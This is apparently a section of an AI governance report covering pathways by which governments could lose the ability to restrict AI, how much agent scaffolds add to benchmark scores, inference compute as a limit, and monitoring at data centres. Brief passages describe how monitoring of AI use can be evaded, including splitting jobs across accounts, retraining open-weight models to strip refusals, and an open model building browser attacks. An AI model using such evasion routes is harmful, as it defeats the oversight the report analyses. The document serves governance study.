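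Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option, in four groups, and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Training over many sites; failed research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer running |
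| Dangerous models | | | Development; release; release of models that can run autonomously |
| Politics | Company influence; states refuse inspection; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

The last column is mostly information that people cannot take back once it exists, such as a published method or a copied model. That makes its ratings more convincing than those for politics, where a "reversible" refusal by a major power could last for decades. The pathways also worsen one another. Each improvement in algorithms, for instance, matters more when many untracked chips are available to run it. Training spread over many sites would weaken a regime that relies on finding large clusters. Barnett expects governments would respond with wider monitoring or lower limits.

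Barnett prioritizes stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them, because training is much easier to restrict than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a normal training run leaves many copies on different machines. A developer that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival government. So once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch every cluster that could run it.

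### Weak points in the plan

The regime allows people to keep using existing models because Barnett assumes that these are not yet "catastrophically dangerous", a phrase the paper defines to include models that substantially help build more dangerous ones. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP reads their letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating this research. If they are, the regime might have to control the use of models from its first day, which Barnett considers close to impossible.

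Automation would also undermine the limits on research. Barnett thinks these are feasible partly because few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. That advantage disappears if AI systems do the research. A long ban on large training runs might even weaken control by speeding up progress on algorithms that make better use of small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms have favoured large runs partly because developers kept buying more compute, and that a lasting shortage could change this.

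The range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year that Barnett cites supports urgency less strongly than it appears to, because a few unusual models raise the average behind the top figure. Even at 3-fold a year, however, the compute limit would need revising within a few years.

Scher and colleagues concede that such a regime would give up useful abilities and the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which supports having the option, adds that restraint could concentrate power, hand an advantage to authoritarian states or provoke a backlash. Progress might also build up during a pause and then reach a society that had not adapted to it.

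The hardest objection to answer is that the regime concentrates power. The regime is easier to verify if chips sit in a few large data centres and a few governments make the decisions, but both conditions give those governments more control over everyone else. The defence is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse, and this persuades only people who think one is reasonably likely.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) favour avoiding heavy regulation now while building governments' ability to regulate competently later. They argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Barnett's immediate proposals are partly compatible with this approach, since they include tracking chips, funding research on monitoring and requiring developers to report what their models can do. But Barnett wants governments to act sooner, because people may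 not recognise the point of no return until it has passed. That reason for caution applies at any date, however, so a government can't use it to decide how much to give up this year.

Some of the early steps also have drawbacks. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services, so that the hardware stays where governments can find it. A university that now owns its chips would then need a cloud company's permission to do its research.

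## Agent scaffolds: what they cost and how much they add

Better algorithms make it cheaper to train a model with a given ability, and developers can get more out of a finished model by improving its scaffold. One premise of the case for early oversight was that turning a model into an agent takes little work. If useful agents took months of engineering, the engineers who build them would be worth overseeing too. Researchers have tested the premise by running the same model in several scaffolds, and found gaps in performance ranging from less than one percentage point to more than forty.

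### The basic loop

A team from Princeton and Stanford wrote mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing faults in software, to find out how small such a program could be. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, puts its core loop at 100 lines of Python. The *mini-swe-agent* documentation adds about 100 more for connecting the model, setting up a workspace and starting the program. In outline, the loop is:

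```
history = instructions + task

repeat:
    reply   = send history to the model
    command = find the command in reply
    output  = run command on the computer
    history = history + reply + output
until output starts with the agreed finishing phrase
```

To fix a bug in the insurer's billing program, the model might list the files, read the one that calculates late fees, change a line and run the tests. Once the tests pass, it issues a command that prints the finishing phrase, and the loop ends.

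The model's only tool here is the command line, where programmers type instructions to read files, edit them and run programs. The scaffold finds each command in the ordinary text of the model's reply, so it works with almost any model. The model keeps no memory between turns, so the scaffold has to send the whole history every time.

### What larger scaffolds add

A long job can produce more history than a model can read at once. Larger scaffolds summarise old turns, or save notes to files and retrieve them when relevant. Many also have dedicated tools for searching and editing, so the model can ask for every mention of "late fee" without writing the command itself. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, add that scaffolds can control what the agent may do and check its work before accepting it. For instance, a scaffold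 might run tests automatically and, if they fail, restore an earlier version of the files.

Some scaffolds divide the work among sub-agents, copies of the model that each have their own instructions and history. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called Triframe, in which a sub-agent gives strategic advice before every action. Other scaffolds give the model less freedom. Agentless, for example, replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence in which the model locates the fault, writes a repair and tests it.

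A capable model can do much of what a scaffold does through the command line alone. It can search with standard commands, write notes to a file and run the tests at any point. An extra scaffold feature therefore helps only if the model would otherwise have done that job badly or not at all.

### Why the loop failed in 2023 and works now

In spring 2023 an open-source project called AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a similar loop. It attracted enormous interest, but it often repeated steps or lost track of its goal, and seldom finished substantial work without help. AutoGPT could search the web and store memories, and mini-SWE-agent has no special tools for either, so a lack of features does not explain AutoGPT's failure.

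The most likely explanation is the model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python programs, which an agent has to fix well enough to pass hidden tests. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports results for more than 80 models run in mini-SWE-agent, ranging from 7.8% for Cohere's Command A to 97.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Even one company's models improved quickly. Guo and colleagues list 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

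Weaker models needed more guidance from the scaffold. SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, lets the model choose each step. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 23.2% of the same tasks in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, where programmers had chosen the steps in advance. Even in Agentless, GPT-4o solved far fewer tasks than a 2026 model does in the bare loop.

Developers now train models in environments that require tool use, and Guo and colleagues say that models increasingly learn planning, checking and error recovery there. The weights then hold skills that programmers once had to build into the scaffold. *Mini-SWE-agent scores up to 74% on SWE-bench in 100 lines of Python* similarly reports that much of the special tooling its developers had emphasised in 2024 was unnecessary a year later. However, newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and general ability,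 so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from practice with tools.

### Evidence that the scaffold adds little

In the best-known comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much richer scaffold with file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python session. The difference is four tasks out of 500. Having the model reason for less time, at a medium setting, had a larger effect, lowering its mini-SWE-agent score to 74.4%. Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own scaffold, so careful engineering may have added a few points.

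Commercial products have not clearly beaten simple loops either. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, compares agents by the length of task they can complete half the time. It found that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 did not outperform METR's default scaffolds. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. The runs in the commercial products cost at most half as much and finished much sooner, so the models may have scored higher in the simple loop partly because they worked longer.

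Adding sub-agents made no clear difference in Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues' *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They gave Codex 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. With sub-agents switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 37. With one, three, six and nine allowed at a time, it solved 37, 38, 36 and 38, respectively.

The largest controlled comparison, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Mini-SWE-agent gave the models only the command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, had separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and no such limit.

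| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in whether attempts succeeded was associated with each factor. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was variation between runs that none of these factors explained.

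The scaffold's 0.3% share of the variation makes its effect sound smaller than it was. Averaged over the three models, the success rate was 92.2% in Pi and 95.2% in OpenCode. Many companies would pay for that improvement, but the scaffold's share is small because a three-point difference hardly helps to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. The model's share is small partly for the same reason and partly because the three models were close in ability. If the same calculation compared only Command A and Claude Opus 5, using Vals AI's figures, the model would account for about 80% of the variation.

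High scores also leave little room for a scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, while Kimi K3 solved 41 in Pi and 45 in OpenCode. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, so the choice of scaffold does not always matter more on difficult tasks.

### Evidence that the scaffold adds a lot

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or HAL, found much bigger differences in 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. They compared scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks with a "generalist" scaffold that they used unchanged on several. The specialised scaffold won 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench. HAL's results page for the sample, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, includes these runs:

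| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 34 of 50 | $506 | $14.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Generalist | 17 of 50 | $128 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5 | SWE-agent | 23 of 50 | $163 | $7.10 |
| GPT-5 | Generalist | 6 of 50 | $58 | $9.60 |
| o4-mini | SWE-agent | 27 of 50 | $259 | $9.60 |
| o4-mini | Generalist | 3 of 50 | $87 | $29.00 |

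The gaps are 34 percentage points for the first two models and 48 for o4-mini. Each row is a single run on a small sample, but chance could not plausibly explain differences this large.

The generalist was awkward for this kind of work because, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues explain, the model had to write Python code for every action, even searching the internet. They regard the results as tentative evidence that specialised scaffolds can beat this particular generalist. On GAIA, a test of questions that require web research, the generalist did better. HAL's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* gives it 74.5%, compared with 30.9% for a specialised research scaffold that cost more than twice as much.

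Nadgir and colleagues found that the best scaffold can depend on the model. In their study, the developer's own scaffold was Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the two Claude models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as GPT-5.4 on these tasks in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher when each model ran in its developer's own scaffold. Reasoning settings were not the same in every test, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, and its scores there still differed by almost 44 points.

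Logs of the runs show how this happened. A task might require a number that the paper's code prints as text and plots in a graph. GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of the graph in 1% of runs in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. Models often resorted to the image after failing to get the code to work, and those answers were right only about half the time. The scaffolds also differed in how often the model repaired the original code and how often it wrote a replacement. Repairs succeeded 95% of the time and replacements 68%.

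Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits the routes to a solution and the model determines how well it follows them.

Scores on public leaderboards also vary with the scaffold. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on varied command-line tasks, such as installing software and interpreting logs. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds and found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. Ordinary users would probably see smaller gaps, since developers can tune a scaffold to a public test before submitting it. Better models also brought large gains. In the Codex scaffold, scores rose from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5.

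### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which scaffolds the researchers chose to compare. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that looks almost the same as Dan and colleagues', testing three closely matched models in three scaffolds on programming tasks. But they found that the variance in scores was 7.8 times as large between scaffolds as between models. Applying their calculation to Dan and colleagues' scores gives the opposite result, with four to five times as much variance between models as between scaffolds.

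Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the benefit of repairing a bad scaffold, while Dan and colleagues measured the benefit of swapping one good scaffold for another. The first team deliberately made its simplest scaffold poor, with long-winded tool descriptions, no retries of failed actions and no help for the model in recovering from errors. Improving it in two stages raised GPT-5.4's score from 55.0% to 63.5% and GLM-5.1's from 52.5% to 65.5%. Dan and colleagues compared three finished scaffolds that people already use.

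A simple scaffold can perform well. Vals AI reports that mini-SWE-agent scores 78.2% with GPT-5.4 and 76.4% with GLM-5.1, well above what Zhang, Xu and colleagues got from their most elaborate scaffold. The comparison is only rough, because they used a selected subset of tasks and stopped agents after 50 steps.

HAL's large gaps look similar. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-5 scored 69.0% on the full set of 500 tasks. Sonnet's score is close to the one it got with SWE-agent on the HAL sample, while GPT-5's is much higher. The generalist agent's poor results therefore aren't evidence that programming agents need an elaborate scaffold. A strong model needs a convenient way to act, and the command line is usually enough for programming.

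How much a scaffold adds also depends on the kind of task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex, so a scaffold that suits software repair can be a poor choice for other command-line work. Web browsing depends even more on the scaffold, which determines how much of a page the model receives and how it can click or type. On WebArena, a test on working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services, GPT-4o scored between 19.2% and 54.6% depending on the scaffold. Those scores come from complete systems that differ in several ways, and the gap may be smaller with newer models.

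A scaffold matters most when it does the job itself. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable server. The scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results, leaving the model almost nothing to decide. Two frontier models scored 97.5, and a script with no model scored 96.8.

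That tie arose partly because the marking rewarded tidy presentation and gave invented records the same score as correct ones. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues left the decisions to the model and compared its records with the true ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open-weight models. They needed both changes to reveal the difference. Strong models are valuable for jobs whose steps nobody can specify in advance. If programmers can foresee every step, they can write the job into ordinary code and hardly need a strong model.

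### The cost of writing a scaffold and the cost of running it

The idea that developers could improve a finished model cheaply is older than today's agents. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, asking it to reason step by step and running it as an agent. To compare them, they estimated each technique's "compute-equivalent gain":

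gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique. A gain of 10 means the technique helped as much as training with ten times the compute would have.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute Davidson and colleagues put at about $50 million, those fractions come to $500,000 and $5,000. Their main example of an agent had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test and required no extra training, but it needed about 80 times as much inference as asking the model directly.

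These figures come from other researchers' papers and leave out the cost of engineers' time. Each gain also applies only to particular tasks, so learning to use a calculator does not make a model better at everything else. The figures are mainly useful as history, because developers now train many of these techniques into their models, and adding them to a 2026 model is unlikely to produce the same gains again.

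The split between a small initial cost and a large running cost has lasted, however. Running costs depend mainly on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A basic loop sends the whole history on every turn, so its token use grows faster than the length of the job. If each turn adds k tokens, then over n turns the model reads:

total = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

At 1,000 tokens per turn, the model processes almost 1.3 million input tokens over a 50-turn job and about 5 million over a 100-turn job. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. Some scaffolds reduce the cost by shortening the history or by caching, which lets the provider charge less for text the model has already processed.

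Tokens per solved task is a fairer measure than tokens per attempt, because a scaffold that gives up early can use few tokens per attempt while solving few tasks. In Dan and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, although its success rates differed by only 1.5 points. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. The typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. In HAL's results, the generalist cut o4-mini's total bill by two-thirds but tripled the cost of each solved task.

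A scaffold that raises a model's success rate can also require it to read many more tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in a scaffold called Terminus 2 and 76.4% in another called Meta-Harness, where it read more than nine times as many tokens in a typical attempt. Even so, most models in Vals AI's tests cost less than $2 per task, and several cost a few cents. The expense becomes a constraint when someone wants to run thousands of agents at once.

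A good scaffold also takes more effort to write than its length suggests, because developers have to discover which design works. Sometimes removing parts improves it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, whose agent went from completing 80% of its tasks to completing all of them when engineers cut its tools from fifteen to two. AI can now do some of this design work. The same paper describes software that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by repeatedly revising the model's scaffold.

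### Where scaffolding is easy

The claim that scaffolding is easy is close to true for software repair, provided the agent has a strong model, a command line and tests to check whether a repair worked. A short loop is then enough, and more elaborate scaffolds have added only a few points to benchmark scores. The benchmarks may somewhat overstate how well simple loops work, because the repairs in SWE-bench Verified have been public for years, and a model that memorized a repair during training needs little help from a scaffold.

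The claim is weaker for browsing the web, for varied work on the command line and for tasks in unfamiliar software, where a poor choice of scaffold can lower scores by ten points or far more. But even there, good designs soon become widely available. OpenHands, OpenCode and Codex are all open source, so most people can download the result of months of engineering. This also makes scaffolds poor control points, since nobody could count them or keep them from a determined user.

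Making an agent dependable is harder than making it capable. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that tried to book flights with the wrong credit card, and point out that a web benchmark gives a zero both to an agent that leaks a customer's card details and to one that declines to answer. The insurer would need limits on which records its agent could change, a log of what it did and someone to approve risky steps. Much of a company's work on a scaffold goes into protections like these, which barely raise benchmark scores, and a criminal could leave most of them out.

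Large gaps between scaffolds also make it harder to establish what a model can do. A safety test of GPT-5.4 that used only CORE-Agent would have missed almost half of the model's ability to reproduce research. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. Testing in several scaffolds would reduce the uncertainty, but someone could still find a better scaffold later.

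## Running models at scale: inference compute as a limit

Anyone can download a good scaffold, but every agent that runs in one occupies expensive chips for as long as it works. Running a single agent costs little, but running a large workforce of them can cost more than training the model did, and at that scale whoever supplies the chips has a chance to notice.

### One copy fits on one server

Developers use 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model so they can finish an enormous calculation within weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less calculation, and the main requirement is memory. A server's chips have to hold all the weights in their high-bandwidth memory, since fetching them from a disk for every word would be too slow.

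A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) at 8 bits per weight. According to Epoch AI, the standard Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 76% more. A server with eight H100s therefore has 640 gigabytes, which is too little, while one with eight H200s has about 1,130, which is enough. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the model to 500 gigabytes, so it fits on the H100 server, usually with a small loss of quality. Commercial providers often spread a model over more chips to serve it faster, but eight are enough to run it, whereas training takes about 10,000 to 100,000.

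One copy can serve several agents at once, and the spare memory limits how many. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, as an example. Its cache takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, which implies about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. The 140 gigabytes left over on the H100 server could hold 500 sessions of 8,000 tokens or 31 sessions of 128,000.

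Serving many sessions together also makes each one much cheaper. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and one read can serve every session in progress. By Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips takes 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user and only 1.3 seconds to do the same for 870 users. A thief with one job to do can tolerate the unused capacity, but a business that competes on price needs enough customers to fill the rack.

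### Why many agents are expensive

*AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, while humans accounted for 1.4 trillion. The agents were mostly rereading text, because their scaffolds resend the history on every turn.

A provider that has kept an agent's KV cache can skip most of the repeated calculation, but the cache takes up memory. SemiAnalysis describes long sessions straining high-bandwidth memory so much that operators have to move caches to ordinary memory or disks. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, points out that memory can fill up while much of a chip's computing speed and bandwidth goes unused.

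Long inputs sharply reduce how much text the world's AI chips can generate. Epoch AI estimated the output of Kimi K2.6 if it ran on every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Those chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of longer agent work. The lower rate is enough for about 14 million simultaneous sessions at 35 tokens a second each.

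Epoch AI estimated demand for inference at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second in May 2026, growing about 10-fold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold. The demand figures rest on rough proxies, including Google's traffic and token use at Meta and Apple, and nobody knows how large the models behind that traffic are. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. If 10,000 engineers used that full allowance for 250 working days, it would cost $750 million, more than four times the cost of the 10²⁶ FLOP training run described earlier.

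Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But so far users have responded to cheaper tokens by using many more of them.

### How many agents the chips could run

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe the steps:

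1. Add up projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make.
2. Work out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that memory could supply.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at the same time.

An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so the estimated number of agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

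The estimated number of agents depends more on the choice of model than on anything else. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, which is between 11 and 58 times as many as with the frontier models. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark helps explain the gap. Its maker, Artificial Analysis, says it replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300. If Epoch AI used a similar figure for DeepSeek, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, and the frontier estimate would mean only one to five agents per chip. Outsiders can't narrow that range much, because developers of closed models don't publish the models' size or design.

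All these totals are upper limits, because they assume that every chip runs agents, with none training models or recommending videos, and that data centres open in time to house the chips. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers, which would leave 7–34 million frontier agents. At current prices those agents would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year, or between $9 and $92 per agent-hour, depending on which revenue figure goes with which number of agents. Leading developers' revenue will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually, so Li and Bye take seriously the possibility of a glut.

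A count of agents also doesn't measure how fast each one works. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. That is far fewer than 33 million, but each copy would think 50 times as fast as a human.

Capacity for running agents is growing faster than computing power. It grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The difference arises because newer chips have improved in more than speed, and Li's index also covers memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In Nvidia's results, a GB300 served 41 times as many agents as an H200, which served only 1.4. Nvidia has an interest in making its new products look good, but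 Artificial Analysis also reports a large improvement between the two generations.

This makes familiar measures of compute less useful. American export rules add up operations per second, so they can treat two clusters as equal even when one can run many more agents. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents has the same weakness.

### Getting more from a model by running it longer

The owner of a cluster can also use it to run fewer agents for longer on each problem. Inference scaling means getting better answers by using more compute when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. OpenAI drew attention to this method in September 2024 with o1, which scored higher on a difficult mathematics exam when it used more compute on each question.

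Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could break forms of oversight that identify dangerous models by their training compute. The essay suggests a rule of thumb, which amounts to:

effective training compute = training compute × (inference multiple)^0.7

Under this rule, increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training compute fivefold. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord's example rounds up to 10²⁷. Its actual training compute would still fall below any legal threshold set at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The result depends heavily on the rule's exponent. The studies behind the rule support values from 0.5 to 1, which would put the model's effective training compute between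 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

Whether anyone would do this depends on how many problems they need to solve. In the Vals AI tests described in the previous section, a programming task cost between a few cents and about $2 with most models. Running 10,000 times as much inference would raise that to roughly $500 to $20,000. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.6 billion, so someone with a handful of hard problems would save almost all of that by running a small model for longer. At $20,000 per problem, inference would cost as much as the training run after 80,000 problems.

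Ord draws other conclusions from this shift in costs. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a certain ability, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips, so the model has less effect on the world at first. The first systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers, which would give researchers and governments some time to study these systems. Stealing a model's weights would also be less worthwhile, because the thief would still have to pay to run the model.

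A revised version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, is more cautious. It says that running models for longer "complicates" compute thresholds but gives two reasons to keep them. Models trained with the most compute can also run for longer, so they will probably remain the most capable. Performance often stops improving after inference has risen by a few orders of magnitude, so a 10,000-fold increase may be mostly wasted. The revision also qualifies the point about theft. A person who wants to solve only a few problems, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, can use a great deal of inference on each, so more models could give the help they need.

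The threshold could instead include inference. Ord objects in his first essay that the law would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A developer can't know at the end of training how long a future customer will run the model on one problem. Ord recommends that testers at least give a model a large inference budget when they check for dangerous abilities.

Developers can also use long inference runs to make training data. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of moves, and DeepMind trained its network to predict the results of the search. After many rounds, the network played at a professional level without search, with a rating of 3,055. With search, its rating was 5,185. If this works for language models, the extra compute will count as training again and the thresholds will apply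 to it. But a developer could then have a much stronger model in its laboratory than any the public has seen. Ord notes that nobody had yet made the full method work on language models.

Newer results support Ord's rule only loosely. The rule is based on studies from 2021 and 2023, before today's reasoning models. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10 for an agent that used about 80 times as much inference, while the rule gives 21. On a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini and scored 88%, while o1-mini and an early version of o1 scored 8–13%. But o3 was also a better-trained model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra inference compute contributed.

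Long runs seem to be most useful when a program can check the answer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A program can check whether an attack works, so the model could keep trying until one did. OpenAI's researchers clearly find more inference useful as well. According to Epoch AI, the value of their coding agents' work, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently doubled about every month. Some of that growth must come from giving agents more tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much a longer run improves a single answer.

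### What the operator of a data centre can see

A developer that serves its own model can read every request and reply, while the company that rents it the chips sees little more than how much computing it does. If a customer rents chips to run an open-weight model, normally only the customer sees the requests. If the customer buys a server and keeps it in an office, no outside operator can provide information about how it is used.

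Inference is also easier to spread out than training. Ord expects this to weaken data-centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls, because many more companies can supply the necessary compute. That effect may be limited, since large racks of closely connected chips ran agents far more efficiently than older servers in the benchmarks, which gives a company that needs many agents a strong reason to use modern data centres. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so most of those data centres are within reach of American law.

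*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI at the point of use, on the scale used in the earlier paper on hardware. They cover monitoring use, verifying what a provider is running and enforcing limits. For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. This is a much better result than for hardware, but commercial use does not mean the technology is ready for a regulator to rely on. A second rater who checked seven of the ratings agreed exactly on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

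The ratings also assume a cooperative provider and users without great skill or resources. Each party in the chain can defeat different controls:

- A user can divide a suspicious job among many accounts, so that each one looks harmless.
- A provider can lie about which model it is running.
- Someone who retrains an open-weight model can remove its built-in refusals, although a platform that hosts the model can still close the account.

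None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

Checking customers' identities is harder for inference than for training. A company that rents a training cluster is usually large, easy to identify and committed for months. A finished model receives an enormous number of requests, many of them from other programs. Ansari concludes that the same cloud companies could keep records for both training and inference, but that nobody has worked out how they should do it for inference.

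Inspecting inference also intrudes on privacy much more than inspecting a training run, which may reveal one company's secrets. An inspector who examines inference may read an insurer's billing records, a patient's questions about a diagnosis or a lawyer's draft. Ansari finds that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. A provider could instead report only totals, such as how many agents each customer runs and for how long. That would reveal far less about individuals, but also almost nothing about what the agents were doing.

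### Harms that need one copy and harms that need millions

Some harms, such as the Firefox attacks, need only one copy of a model. GLM 5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so a criminal could do the same and attack before people updated their browsers. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 rents an eight-chip server for about two and a half days. No limit on computing power could stop a job that small without also stopping much ordinary work. Reading the requests might reveal the job, but a criminal who ran the model on a private server would avoid that too. Help with a biological weapon poses the same problem.

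Other harms would require a very large number of agents running at once, such as holding persuasive conversations with a whole country's voters or replacing a large part of a workforce within a year. At one to five agents per chip, 100,000 frontier agents would occupy 20,000 to 100,000 GB300s, about as many chips as developers use for training. The operator of those chips would almost certainly notice a customer of that size.

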